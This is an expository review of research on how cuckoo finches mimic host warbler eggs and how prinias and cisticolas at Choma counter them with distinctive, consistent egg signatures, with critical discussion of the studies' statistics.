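Relative to the variety among the hosts, though, the finches have copied prinias better than red-faced cisticolas. A finch egg differs from a random prinia's egg about as much (0.625) as another prinia's egg would (0.651). A mimic of a whole population could hardly do better, yet the average difference is still larger than the one at which prinias begin to reject eggs. Finch eggs in red-faced cisticola nests differ more from the host's (0.471) than another cisticola's would (0.381), so cisticolas can look for a consistent species difference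 as well as an individual one.

Even if birds threw out foreign eggs at random, prinias would get a higher value on the second index than cisticolas, because the foreign eggs in their nests would differ more from their own. Spottiswoode and Stevens reply that the comparison is sound because they gave all three species harder decisions than random swaps would have produced. This reduces the problem, but it would be better to test each species with eggs that differ from its own by the same measured amounts.

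The rejection counts are more reassuring. Two random red-faced cisticola eggs differ by only 0.381 on average, and the researchers tried to choose foreign eggs that differed from the host's by less than that. If cisticolas needed differences as large as prinias do, they should have kept most of the foreign eggs. They rejected more than half, so they are almost certainly more discriminating than prinias.

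The species also used different traits. Red-faced cisticolas rejected eggs based on a combination of colour and pattern contrast. When the markings on the foreign egg stood out about as much as those on the host's own egg, a difference in colour had no detectable effect. When the contrast was very different, the cisticolas threw out eggs of a different colour and kept those of a similar one. Real finch eggs differ from red-faced cisticola eggs in both traits, but also in brightness, marking size and the spread of the markings, none of which predicted rejection. With 59 trials, the experiment may have been too small to detect weaker effects. Rattling cisticolas relied on colour and marking size, with marking size accounting for about two-thirds of the explained variation. It therefore seems unlikely that any one trait is best for every host, because the most useful trait depends on how the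 parasite's eggs differ from the host's own.

### Can variety make up for a crude eye?

To estimate how often each host would reject a real finch egg, which the two indices don't measure, Spottiswoode and Stevens simulated a finch that lays at random. They paired a randomly chosen prinia egg with a randomly chosen finch egg 999 times, measured the differences and used their regression formula to calculate the probability that the prinia would reject the finch egg. For red-faced cisticolas they had only seven finch eggs, so they compared each of 50 host eggs with a random one of the seven and did this five times, for a total of 250 pairs.

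The average probability of rejection was 49% for prinias and 52% for red-faced cisticolas. These similar probabilities suggest that variety and fine discrimination can substitute for each other, as in the simple model where protection depends only on the ratio of the host's threshold to the spread of eggs in the population. Dividing the second index by the first gives 0.72 for prinias and 0.74 for red-faced cisticolas.

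The averages don't show how differently the risk of rejection was distributed in the two hosts' nests. In prinia nests, the probability of rejection was spread fairly evenly from 5% to nearly 100%. Spottiswoode and Stevens point out that an advantage for hosts with rare egg types could produce this spread, because it tends to stop any one kind of finch egg from doing better than the rest. In red-faced cisticola nests, no pairing of finch egg and host had more than an 80% chance of rejection, and some finch eggs were almost certain to fool particular hosts. The researchers speculate that many finches can get past this host's defences.

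Seven eggs may be too few to support that conclusion. Repeating the draw five times produces more pairs but no new finch eggs, and a few more nests with unusual finch eggs could change both the average and the range. The agreement between 49% and 52% is also less impressive than it looks. The formulas explain only about a quarter of the variation in each host's decisions, and a loose fit tends to produce averages close to the rejection rates in the original trials, which were 50% and 56%. If finch eggs also differ from host eggs in ways that the researchers didn't measure, the true rates could be higher.

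They could also be lower. Each trial used a single foreign egg, but Stevens and colleagues found that prinias get worse at rejecting foreign eggs when these make up more of the clutch. A finch that lays repeatedly in the same nest should therefore do better than the simulation suggests. The 2011 figures also don't include how many of its own eggs each species throws out by mistake, which is needed for a full comparison. Dixit and colleagues addressed this in 2026.

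The comparison is also limited to three species, which would line up in the predicted order one time in six even if variety and discrimination were unrelated. It is good evidence that variety can compensate for poor discrimination in prinias, but weaker evidence for a general rule that hosts evolve one defence at the expense of the other.

### A host that may have won

Unlike the other species, the rattling cisticola defends itself against a parasite it doesn't appear to have. Spottiswoode and Stevens found no sign of cuckoo finches in 95 recent breeding records from the site, or in another 116 from 1969 to 1991. Yet it lays more varied eggs than red-faced cisticolas do and rejected 62% of the foreign eggs in its nests.

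Spottiswoode and Stevens suggest that cuckoo finches once parasitised rattling cisticolas at Choma, but that the cisticolas' combination of varied eggs and fairly sharp discrimination defeated them. Cuckoo finches parasitise the species elsewhere in Africa, so it is a suitable host. Similarly, several European birds that would make good hosts for the common cuckoo strongly reject foreign eggs, even though cuckoos rarely parasitise them. Real finch eggs would probably match a rattling cisticola's clutch less well than the experimental eggs did, so a finch that tried again might have very little success.

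The last part is the least convincing. Rattling cisticolas are intermediate rather than outstanding in both defences, and the difference they need before rejecting an egg is 0.81 times the average difference between their eggs. This ratio is slightly worse than that of either host that cuckoo finches still use. It is based on only 23 rejected eggs, so it may be quite inaccurate, but nothing in the two indices explains why the finches no longer use this host but still use the others.

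It is also unclear why rattling cisticolas have kept their defences. Varied eggs probably have a disadvantage, since some colours hide an egg or protect it from the sun better than others. The village weaver, an African bird whose eggs also vary greatly, has lost some of that variety where people introduced it to places without its parasite, the diederik cuckoo. The change in its eggs is consistent with protection from sunlight. These introduced weavers now reject fewer foreign eggs, apparently because their own eggs have become more alike and not because the birds have become worse at recognising foreign ones. If rattling cisticolas had been free of parasites for a long time, one would expect their eggs to have become less varied too.

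Cuckoo finches may have stopped parasitising the species only recently, or keeping its defences may do it little harm. Finches may also still make occasional attempts that researchers have missed, and a low rate of failed attempts might be enough to maintain the defence. Or the species may have inherited its habits from an ancestor that was a host. Spottiswoode and Stevens note that a comparison across the warbler family tree would help distinguish old defences from new ones.

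### What the prinia has just seen

A prinia's decision also depends on whether she has reason to expect a foreign egg. Feeney and colleagues tested this at 51 prinia nests, using preserved female cuckoo finches and the southern red bishops they resemble. They showed each pair only one specimen, on a perch about 1.5 metres from the nest, and left it there for five minutes after a prinia noticed it. They then replaced one of the pair's eggs with another prinia's.

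Prinias rejected the egg at 10 of the 17 nests where they had seen a female finch (59%), 10 of the 16 where they had seen a female bishop (63%), and 7 of the 18 where they had seen a male bishop (39%). The male bishop was the control. It is bright and distinctive, and had provoked the least aggression in the earlier trials.

On these raw counts, the gap between the males and the females could well be chance. But foreign eggs varied in how well they matched the clutch, and when the researchers accounted for differences in colour, seeing a female had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.03). The result is plausible and fits findings in other hosts, but 51 nests are too few to estimate precisely how much a sighting matters.

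It makes sense for a prinia to reject odd eggs more readily after seeing a cuckoo finch. Suppose one of her three eggs looks slightly odd. If it is a finch's and she keeps it, she loses the two chicks she could have raised. If it is her own and she throws it out, she loses one. She should therefore reject it if the chance that it is foreign is more than one in three.

About a fifth of prinia nests at Choma receive a finch egg. With no other information, a prinia should reject an odd egg only if its appearance is at least twice as likely for a finch egg as for one of her own. If seeing a finch raises the chance of parasitism to one half, she should reject it unless its appearance is at least twice as likely for one of her own. A prinia that has seen a finch will therefore reject many eggs that she would otherwise keep, even though her template and eyesight are the same.

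This caution led to mistakes in the experiment. At two of the 16 nests where the pair had seen a harmless female bishop, the prinias threw out one of their own eggs and left the foreign one. Prinias that had seen a female finch or a male bishop made no such mistakes, but two cases are too few to conclude much from the difference.

Prinias treat both female cuckoo finches and female bishops as dangerous, which seems to have cancelled the advantage a finch would otherwise get near the nest by looking like a bishop. Feeney and colleagues suggest that this is worthwhile at Choma because parasitism is consistently common there. They predict that where cuckoo finches are scarcer, prinias should be slower to reject eggs after seeing either female, and the finch's disguise should work better.

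## What makes a signature hard to copy and easy for its owner to recognise?

Even a cautious host can react only to differences she can see. A good signature makes a parasite's egg likely to look very different from her own, because few other females lay eggs with the same combination of traits. The signature also has to look much the same on every egg she lays, or she will mistake her own eggs for a parasite's.

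### Unpredictable combinations

Extra traits help a host less if one predicts another. Biologists measure how unpredictable a population's eggs are with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is higher when it is harder to guess what a randomly chosen female's egg looks like.

For k traits that follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several traits at once), the entropy is

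H = (k/2) ln(2πe) + ½ ln det Σ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies and how closely each pair of traits varies together. If each egg is plotted as a point in k dimensions, the determinant, det Σ, grows with the space the eggs fill. Natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats.

The covariance of two traits is their correlation multiplied by both of their standard deviations, so the formula splits into separate parts for spread and correlation:

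H = (k/2) ln(2πe) + (ln s₁ + ln s₂ + … + ln sₖ) + ½ ln det R

The standard deviations s₁, s₂ and so on measure the spread of each trait, and R is the table of correlations between traits. The correlation term, ½ ln det R, is zero if the traits are all uncorrelated and negative otherwise.

With two traits and a correlation of r, det R is 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 therefore changes the entropy by ½ ln 0.36, or about −0.51 nats. Since e^−0.51 is about 0.6, the eggs fill only 60% as much space as they would if the traits were uncorrelated. Cutting the standard deviation of one trait by 40% would have the same effect. A correlation of 0.3 lowers the entropy by only about 0.05 nats, so weak correlations do little harm.

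Lower entropy (H) makes it easier for parasites to fool hosts. If parasite eggs vary in the same way as host eggs and hosts accept only very close matches, the chance that a host accepts a random parasite egg is proportional to e^−H. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each trait has a standard deviation of 1 and a host accepts any egg within 0.5 of her own in both traits. She accepts 7.6% of parasite eggs if the traits are uncorrelated, 12% if their correlation is 0.8, and 28% if it is perfect.

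Some correlation between egg traits is likely unless selection works against it. Larger markings tend to cover more of the shell, and the same pigment, protoporphyrin, colours both reddish-brown backgrounds and markings. Each trait can also vary only within limits, because an egg may need to stay hidden or keep out sunlight. A species that can't produce more extreme colours or patterns can still make its eggs more distinctive by combining the existing ones less predictably.

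### Hosts and their unparasitised relatives

In *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures* (2015), Eleanor Caves and three other biologists tested whether parasitism has this effect. They used eggs that a private collector gathered around Choma from the 1970s to the 1990s. The eggs came from 11 warbler species, five of them hosts of the cuckoo finch, and 11 weaver species, seven of them hosts of the diederik cuckoo.

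They calculated each species' entropy from nine traits, using one egg per clutch. The traits were luminance, the five pattern measures that Spottiswoode and Stevens used, and the light caught by three of the four types of single cone. They left out the fourth because the four values always add up to one, so including it would have made the determinant zero.

Parasitised species had higher entropy, by 1.04 (standard error 0.31) on the study's rescaled measure. Greater spread in individual traits contributed 0.63 to this difference (standard error 0.28), and weaker correlations between traits contributed 0.40 (standard error 0.10). The evidence is stronger for correlation (p = 0.0006) than for spread (p = 0.034), even though spread accounts for more of the difference.

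The correlation result also depended less on which species were counted as hosts. Five of the "unparasitised" species are parasitised elsewhere in Africa, or by other parasites in Zambia. Whether the researchers counted these species as hosts or left them out, the correlation component remained clearly higher in hosts, while the difference in spread was no longer statistically significant. According to the paper's summary, weaker correlations mainly drove the higher entropy. It would be safer to say that the weaker correlations are the part of the difference least likely to be due to chance.

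The comparison left out three weaver species that are hosts but lay plain eggs, because the entropy formula can't handle pattern measures that don't vary. The result therefore applies to hosts with patterned eggs and doesn't show that parasitism always produces elaborate signatures.

The rattling cisticola, which may have defeated its parasite at Choma, had the weakest correlations of any unparasitised warbler. Only four of the warblers that are current hosts had weaker correlations. This fits the idea that the rattling cisticola used to be a host.

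A need to recognise eggs could favour uncorrelated traits even when no second species is involved. Common murres breed in dense colonies without nests. If their eggs serve as identity signals, the eggs' traits should be repeatable within females, variable between them and uncorrelated with one another. In *Multicomponent shell traits are consistent with an individual recognition function*, Ducay, Luro and colleagues (2021) examined the eggs' size, shape, background colour and spotting, and concluded that the eggs are consistent with individual recognition.

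### Intricate patterns

Entropy describes the variety of eggs in a population, while complexity describes the pattern on a single egg. If every prinia laid the same intricately scribbled egg, each egg would be complex but the population would have no signatures. Complexity makes an egg harder to copy, and variety limits how many nests a good copy will work in.

A pattern's complexity is, loosely, how hard it is to reproduce. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov defined it precisely as the length of the shortest computer program that can recreate an object, but no general method can calculate this length. Biologists therefore have to choose features of a pattern that stand in for complexity and check whether birds respond to them.

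*Pattern recognition algorithm reveals how birds evolve individual egg pattern signatures* (Stoddard, Kilner and Town, 2014) studies hosts of the common cuckoo using a computer program called NaturePatternMatch. The program finds distinctive local features in a photograph of an egg and describes the shape of each as a list of numbers. It then looks for similar features on other eggs, largely regardless of their position, size or orientation. A clutch has a recognisable signature if its eggs match one another better than they match other females' eggs.

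In theory, an effective signature should be repeatable, distinctive and complex. Stoddard, Kilner and Town found in 2014 that recognisable signatures don't need all three properties, and that different hosts have evolved effective signatures in different ways. According to *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law*, their results showed that signatures of intermediate complexity were the easiest to recognise. The recognition was done by a computer, which is only a rough guide to what a bird finds difficult, but an elaborate pattern does give a female more details to reproduce each time she lays.

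The Weber's law study then tested complexity on living prinias. It measured complexity as a weighted sum of six traits, including the number of pattern features, how much their positions vary and how much brightness changes across the egg. The researchers chose the weights so that differences in complexity between the foreign egg and the host's clutch best predicted rejection. They had chosen foreign eggs that looked like a good match, and the prinias rejected only 19 of the 119 in the analysis.

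The researchers fitted the weights to the same trials, which partly guarantees that complexity will predict rejection. The comparison with real cuckoo finch eggs is more convincing. All the foreign eggs in the trials came from other prinias, so the weights weren't chosen to separate finches from prinias, yet finch eggs still had significantly less complex patterns than prinia eggs.

Complexity also has a possible disadvantage. Weber's law says that whether an animal notices a difference depends on its size relative to the quantities it is comparing. Two extra spots are easy to see on an egg with ten (a 20% difference) and hard to see on one with fifty (4%). The researchers tested this by describing the difference between a foreign egg of complexity a and a host clutch of complexity b as

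|a − b| / bᵏ

If prinias responded to absolute differences, k should be close to 0, and if they followed Weber's law, close to 1. The results supported Weber's law.

If parasites matched their hosts' eggs in complexity, simpler eggs would help hosts because any remaining differences would be easier to see. But as long as finch eggs are simpler, prinias benefit from keeping their patterns complex, because the difference in complexity is itself a useful cue. For example, if prinia eggs had fifty spots and finch eggs forty, a prinia whose eggs had only forty-two would lose most of that difference.

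### Should hosts be both distinctive and consistent?

A signature that a parasite can't match is useful only if the female can recognise her own eggs. How strict she should be depends on how much her eggs vary, and the best threshold minimises the combined losses from accepting a parasite's eggs and rejecting her own.

Suppose that one nest in five receives a foreign egg. Let A be the chance that a host accepts it and R the chance that she rejects any one of her own eggs. Accepting the foreign egg costs her the whole brood, so the share of her eggs that survive both kinds of error is

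(1 − 0.2A)(1 − R)

The table shows the share she loses if the eggs vary in one trait, parasites match the host population as a whole, and she uses the best possible threshold.

| Standard deviation within a clutch | Standard deviation between females is 1 | Standard deviation between females is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| 0.2 | 6.6% | 3.6% |

Halving the variation within clutches helps a host as much as doubling the variation between females. Doubling both doesn't help, so hosts gain nothing from becoming more distinctive if they become less consistent to the same degree.

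Biologists have traditionally expected parasitism to favour both distinctiveness and consistency, since each reduces errors. Host species with more of one should then have more of the other. An alternative, strategy-blocking, is that success with one defence weakens selection for the other. In the table, halving the variation within clutches saves 4.9% of eggs when females differ little from one another but only 3.0% when they differ a lot. If this smaller benefit does not outweigh the drawbacks, hosts should evolve one defence or the other, and the two should be negatively correlated in host species but not in their unparasitised relatives.

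Caves and colleagues compared these predictions in 2021, using 806 clutches from 25 warbler and weaver species. They measured consistency in the 704 clutches that had at least two eggs. For distinctiveness, they reused the two components of entropy from the 2015 comparison, calling the spread of individual traits "absolute distinctiveness" and the unpredictability of trait combinations "combinatorial distinctiveness". The entropy measures were available for only 22 of the species, again because the other three lay plain eggs.

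Hosts were no more consistent than other species (p = 0.91), which is hard to reconcile with the traditional view. They had higher combinatorial distinctiveness, but this result was partly guaranteed because the values came from the earlier study. Their absolute distinctiveness was not clearly higher, although the original analysis, which gave more weight to species with larger samples, had found a difference.

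Species with higher absolute distinctiveness were less consistent, whether or not they had parasites. This can't be due to strategy-blocking alone, because species without parasites should have little need for either defence. The results for combinatorial distinctiveness fitted strategy-blocking better, because it was negatively related to consistency among hosts (p = 0.03), with no detectable relationship among other species (p = 0.84).

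But this contrast between hosts and other species is weak. The slope among unparasitised species was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.12, so it could easily be as steep as the −0.18 among hosts. A test of whether the two slopes differ gave p = 0.05. The difference was no longer significant when Caves and colleagues allowed for how closely the species are related, counted species with parasites elsewhere as hosts, or removed two outlying species. They point out that these checks had little statistical power. The data count against a general tendency for hosts to develop both defences, but they don't show that strategy-blocking is the reason.

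The measures help to explain why red-faced cisticolas and prinias both rejected about half of the finch eggs in the 2011 simulation, even though cisticola eggs look far less varied. The cisticola has the lowest absolute distinctiveness of any warbler in the sample, but both species have high combinatorial distinctiveness and low consistency. The cisticola's defence may therefore depend on varied combinations as well as sharp discrimination.

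Some of the best evidence for the traditional view comes from introduced hosts such as the village weaver, in which different females' eggs became more alike in places without the parasite. Caves and colleagues cite studies in which each female's own eggs also became less consistent over 100 to 200 years. We would not expect both defences to decline if parasites had been maintaining only one of them. These studies follow the same species over time, so they avoid unknown differences between species, but there are very few of them.

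### Repeating a random design

The negative relationship with absolute distinctiveness could have a mechanical cause. Caves and colleagues suggest that a process that marks eggs unpredictably will make eggs differ more between females, but also more within each clutch. Comparing females within a single species can separate this explanation from differences in selection between species.

*Repeatable randomness, invariant properties, and the design of biological signatures of identity* (Dixit, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the distinctiveness and consistency of 125 clutches of prinia eggs. It measures the distance between eggs as in the earlier comparisons, but uses only the five pattern measures. A clutch was more distinctive the farther a randomly chosen egg was from the average prinia egg, and more consistent the closer two of its eggs, chosen at random, were to each other. More distinctive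 clutches tended to be less consistent (r = −0.39, 95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.23).

Part of this correlation may come from the method. If a female's eggs vary a lot, one picked at random will on average be further from the population mean, even if her typical egg is unremarkable. Variable clutches will therefore tend to look distinctive. Averaging several eggs from each female would reduce the problem.

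Dixit and colleagues' theoretical argument for a trade-off, that a process can't be both random and repeatable, also has a gap. The randomness could come from the genes each female happens to inherit, and her body could then follow the same instructions for every egg. Dixit and colleagues give the example of paper wasps, whose individually distinctive faces stay the same because each wasp produces its face only once. A bird has to colour a new shell for each egg, so random disturbances have more chances to interfere, which makes a signature harder to repeat in practice but not logically impossible.

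Whatever the limit, a host can avoid some of its effects by paying attention to traits that stay the same within her clutch and differ between females, which the researchers call invariant properties. To look for them, they photographed each egg from four sides and stitched the images together. They then matched markings of similar shape on pairs of eggs and compared their position, orientation and size. They used 219 pairs from the same clutch and 219 from different clutches.

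Matching markings were closer in size on eggs from the same clutch than on eggs from different clutches. Their positions and orientations differed as much within clutches as between them. This could be because the egg moves and rotates in the shell gland while the pigment goes on, which would shift and turn the markings without changing their size.

A prinia should therefore rely on the size of matching markings and ignore their position and orientation. The rejection trials showed no sign of this, as differences in size, position and orientation all failed to predict which eggs prinias threw out. However, prinias rejected only 19 eggs in these trials, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. This measure of size may also be too fine for a prinia to see. Across pairs of eggs, it was unrelated to the coarser measure that predicted rejection in the first egg-swapping experiments.

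### A host that makes few mistakes of either kind

The zitting cisticola has a different way to limit errors. Its eggs come in six types, and it rejects almost every foreign egg of another type and accepts most that match its own. In their February 2026 paper, Dixit and colleagues compared this species with three other hosts of the cuckoo finch. They again swapped eggs between nests of the same species and tested which differences in egg traits predicted rejection. They used cluster analysis, which groups similar values, to see whether those traits came in distinct types.

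| Host | Trials | Traits that predicted rejection | Traits that come in two types | Variation in rejection explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zitting cisticola | 90 | Colour, marking size, darkness of markings | All three | 70% |
| Croaking cisticola | 50 | Colour, coverage, darkness of markings | Colour | 43% |
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 157 | Colour, coverage, spread of markings | None | 36% |
| Red-faced cisticola | 58 | Darkness of markings, number of pattern features | None | 34% |

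The figure for croaking cisticolas comes from a model of colour and coverage alone, because some of their eggs have no markings to measure. Among the marked eggs, colour and the darkness of the markings explained 76% of the variation.

Zitting cisticolas threw out one of their own eggs in only one of the 90 trials, the lowest rate of the four species. They also had the lowest rate of false acceptances (40%, compared with about 50% for the others), even though they happened to receive too many eggs of their own type. To correct for this, the researchers paired host eggs at random with real cuckoo finch eggs and used their rejection models to estimate that zitting cisticolas would accept 15.2% of cuckoo finch eggs and prinias 34.7%.

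The same models predict that zitting cisticolas will reject 11.0% of their own eggs, far more than they did. They rejected three of the 38 foreign eggs of their own type (8%), so they may recognise their own eggs by something the researchers didn't measure. A foreign egg might also draw attention away from a slightly odd egg of their own. The models predict much higher rates of false rejection for prinias and red-faced cisticolas than for zitting cisticolas, and an only slightly higher rate for croaking cisticolas.

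The difference between the 34.7% for prinias and the 51% of finch eggs they accepted in the 2011 simulation doesn't show that prinias have improved. In the earlier trials, the researchers deliberately gave many birds difficult matches, while those in 2022 and 2023 used eggs chosen roughly at random. The two rejection models also contain different pattern traits, measured in different ways. The finch eggs differ too, with the later sample of 129 collected between 2012 and 2023. A change in the birds, the parasites or the methods could account for the gap. To find out which, someone would have to measure both sets of eggs in the same way and run each through both models.

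The comparison between species within the 2026 study is fairer because the researchers used the same methods for both. But they had only 34 finch eggs from zitting cisticola nests, so the 15.2% is a rough estimate.

### Why distinct types can help

Dixit and colleagues used simulations to explore why egg types might reduce errors. They gave host and parasite eggs the same distribution in a single trait, and compared a population with continuous variation to one whose eggs formed two clusters. Both populations had the same overall standard deviation. Each simulated nest held three host eggs, and half of the nests also received a parasite egg.

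In one version, hosts in both populations rejected any egg that differed from their own typical egg by more than a threshold. The table below shows a similar case. The overall standard deviation is 1, and the two types are centred 1.9 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.31.

| Threshold | Parasite eggs accepted, continuous variation | Parasite eggs accepted, two types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 37% |
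| 1.0 | 52% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 79% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 96% |

With two types, few eggs lie between the clusters, so a host can raise her threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 and lose fewer of her own eggs without accepting many more parasite eggs. Once the threshold reaches the other cluster, acceptance of parasite eggs rises quickly. These figures agree with the published simulations, in which two types had the advantage at thresholds between about 1.0 and 2.2 standard deviations.

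At a strict threshold, however, two types do worse than continuous variation, because half of the parasite eggs belong to the host's own cluster and many of them are very close to her eggs. Types are therefore better only when hosts have a reason to be lenient. In the simulations, hosts had a reason because eggs varied as much within each clutch as typical eggs did from one female to another. A species with more consistent clutches could use a stricter threshold and might do better with continuous variation.

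Hosts may also ignore small differences altogether and simply reject any egg of a different type. Under this category rule, a female never rejects her own eggs as long as they all belong to one type. With n equally common types, she accepts one parasite egg in n, as before. Parasites reach only a share P of the nests, so false acceptances occur in

P/n

of all nests. With half of the nests parasitised and two types, this is 25%. With a fifth of them parasitised and six types, it is only 3.3%.

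The zitting cisticola behaves almost exactly like this, breaking the rule in only four of the 90 trials. Its types are not quite equally common, which should raise false acceptances slightly above one in six, but the estimate of 15.2% isn't precise enough to show such a small increase.

Continuous variation can work better than the category rule. Suppose a host judges three independent, continuous traits, each with a standard deviation of 1 between females, and a fifth of nests are parasitised. If her own eggs vary by 0.2 in each trait, the best threshold limits her losses from both errors to about 1.2%, compared with 3.3% for six types. If they vary by 0.4, she loses about 5.1%. Distinct types are most useful to hosts that can't lay very consistent eggs or judge small differences reliably.

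Dixit and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea of a strict trade-off between the two errors, but the trade-off still exists for any given set of eggs. A zitting cisticola that began to reject eggs for small differences within her own type would reject a few more parasite eggs, but also more of her own. Types let her tolerate those differences and still reject most parasite eggs, so both error rates can be lower than in a species without types.

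The field evidence can't show that types caused the low error rates. It covers only four species, and only one, the zitting cisticola, has types in every trait that predicts rejection. That species may differ from the others in some way the researchers didn't consider. Dixit and colleagues argue that sharper discrimination is an unlikely explanation because it should reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. More distinctive or more consistent eggs could reduce both errors, but they reply that species with more distinctive eggs usually have less consistent ones. These arguments make the alternative explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

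Selection doesn't directly favour types, even when they benefit the population, which may explain why prinias don't have them. It acts on individual females, and a female can't inherit a population's distribution of eggs. Sometimes selection even acts against types. If all the finches copy either blue or white eggs, a host that lays eggs of an intermediate colour will rarely receive a finch egg that matches her own well. Her daughters may do well for the same reason, and over time intermediate eggs could fill the gap between blue and white.

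Genetics may influence how easily this happens. Distinct types usually depend on a few genes with large effects, while many genes with small effects tend to produce continuous variation. Selection for more complex patterns could involve more genes and so blur the types. Prinias may have lost their distinct types or never had them. Dixit and colleagues leave open whether zitting cisticolas will eventually lose theirs, or whether their genetics or ecology will prevent it.

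## How do mimics respond when host eggs diversify?

A female cuckoo finch lays one type of egg all her life, so finches can respond to new prinia eggs in only two ways. Over generations, the mix of egg types in the finch population can change, because females leave more daughters when prinias accept their eggs. A female may also do better by laying in different nests or by laying several eggs in the same one.

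### A maternal line for each kind of egg

Some cuckoo finches lay eggs that mimic those of prinias, while others in the same area mimic those of cisticolas. If a daughter's eggs depended on both parents, a female from the prinia line that mated with a male raised by cisticolas would have daughters whose eggs matched neither host well. In 1933 the geneticist Reginald Punnett suggested that parasites might avoid this if the W chromosome controlled egg appearance. Female birds have a Z and a W chromosome while males have two Zs, so the W passes only from mother to daughter, and a female would lay her mother's type of egg whoever her father was. She would also have to lay in the right nests, which she could do by learning as a chick which species raised her.

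Alternatively, females might mate only with males raised by the same host, and the host races would then be turning into separate species. Spottiswoode, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host–parasite coevolutionary arms race*, tested both ideas with DNA from 196 cuckoo finches from 141 nests around Choma. They sequenced part of the mitochondrial DNA of 145 birds. Mitochondria also pass down from the mother, so their DNA identifies the maternal line.

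The finches' maternal lines matched their egg types without exception. The lines that mimic prinias and cisticolas split an estimated 2.3 million years ago. Each of the three cisticola hosts has its own finch lines. The red-faced cisticola has two, one that lays bright, spotted eggs and one that lays dull, blotched eggs. Prinias also have two, one that lays blue to white eggs and one that lays red to white eggs. Maternal inheritance therefore explains both how finches mimic different hosts and much of the variety in the eggs that mimic a single host's signatures.

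The rest of the genome showed no such divisions. The researchers compared 6,184 stretches of DNA from the ordinary chromosomes of 38 unrelated finches. Only about 0.2% of the variation separated finches that mimic prinias from those that mimic cisticolas, an amount chance could produce (p = 0.071). The finches at Choma evidently interbreed freely.

An egg that closely mimics those of one host species is nearly useless in another species' nest. Of 276 parasitised nests, 1.8% held a finch egg that mimicked the wrong host species, and the hosts always rejected the egg or deserted the nest. The true share of nests with such eggs is probably higher, as with other counts of parasitism.

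Common cuckoos that lay blue eggs also belong to a maternal line about 2.6 million years old, according to *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs*. But Spottiswoode and colleagues cite work on another line of common cuckoos that mimics the different eggs of several hosts, and on greater honeyguides, whose eggs differ in size and shape between hosts in ways that recent maternal ancestry doesn't explain. Punnett's hypothesis fits the cuckoo finch better than it fits brood parasites in general.

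### The egg that finches haven't copied

Maternal inheritance makes useful variants harder to combine. Most chromosomes come in pairs that exchange segments, so a chick can inherit useful variants from both parents, but almost all of the W chromosome passes from mother to daughter unchanged. If one finch line evolves a better egg colour and another evolves better markings, no daughter can inherit both. The second improvement has to arise by mutation in the line that already has the first. Selection on the W is also less efficient, because a helpful variant can spread only along with any harmful ones on the same chromosome.

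The olive-green eggs that some prinias lay may be an example of this limit. The olive colour comes from a mixture of the blue-green pigment biliverdin and the reddish-brown pigment protoporphyrin. One of the finch lines that copy prinias lays blue eggs and the other lays red, but neither lays olive. Punnett showed that crossing a chicken breed that lays blue eggs with one that lays red eggs could produce hens that laid olive-green ones. But in cuckoo finches, a female from the blue line that mates with a male from the red line will still have daughters that lay blue or white eggs.

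Prinias don't seem to have this limitation. Among 121 females, Spottiswoode and colleagues found no connection between maternal line and egg appearance, so both parents probably contribute to it. In Takasu's models, hosts can keep changing in cycles when both parents contribute to egg appearance in only one of the two species, as appears to be the case here.

Olive eggs are only one example, however, and they have become more common among prinias only recently, so finches may not have had time to copy them. The genes responsible are also hard to find, because the usual method relies on recombination to separate the effects of neighbouring genes. If olive prinia eggs remain common for several more decades and no finch copies them, the case for a genetic limit will be much stronger.

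### Forty years of eggs

The finches may still be able to match changes in prinia egg colour within the range of colours finches already produce. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, compared eggs they measured at Choma in 2007–2009 with a private collection from the same area. The older eggs date from 1969 to 2002, mostly the 1970s and 1980s. The colour comparison used 128 old and 304 recent prinia eggs, and 30 old and 58 recent finch eggs.

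Egg colours became more varied in both species. When the researchers plotted the colours as a bird would see them and corrected for sample size, each species' recent eggs filled nearly four times as much of the colour space as its old ones. Prinia eggs also became more extreme in colour, and olive ones increased the most. The most common finch egg colour changed from red to blue.

The later genetic results suggest how finches could change so quickly. One maternal line lays blue to white eggs and the other lays red to white eggs, so for the population to shift from red to blue, the blue line only has to leave more daughters. Among females with suitable DNA samples from 2007 to 2014, 34 belonged to the blue line and 25 to the red. Finches can track host egg colours this way without new mutations, but they would probably need new mutations to lay olive eggs.

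Changes in pattern were less consistent:

| Trait | Prinia average | Variety among prinias | Finch average | Variety among finches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common marking size | Larger | Less | No clear change | More |
| Dominance of that size | Greater | Less | Slightly greater | Less |
| Share of shell covered | No clear change | More | No clear change | More |
| Spread of markings between the two ends | No clear change | More | More even | More |
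| Contrast with background | Lower | Less | Lower | Less |

Rare-type advantage predicts the growing variety in coverage and in the spread of markings. The change in marking size is harder to explain, because prinia markings became larger and so moved towards the larger finch average. Yet when Spottiswoode and Stevens compared individual eggs, they concluded that finches had become worse at matching prinias in marking size and coverage, and better at matching them in contrast and spread.

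### Pursuit or drift?

Egg colours could also change through drift, as some females leave more daughters by chance. Drift could make either species' eggs more varied, but it probably wouldn't make finch eggs match those of the prinias living at the same time. Spottiswoode and Stevens tested for such a match by comparing each set of prinia eggs with both the old and the recent finch eggs.

Old prinia eggs were closer in colour to old finch eggs than to recent finch eggs, and the difference was statistically significant in 94% of repeated tests with equal numbers of finch eggs. Recent prinia eggs were closer to recent finch eggs than to old ones, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was significant in only 26% of tests with equal samples. The researchers had expected a smaller effect in this second comparison, because today's prinias descend from birds that had already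 escaped the older finches' mimicry. Still, the evidence that finch eggs follow changes in prinia eggs comes mainly from the first comparison.

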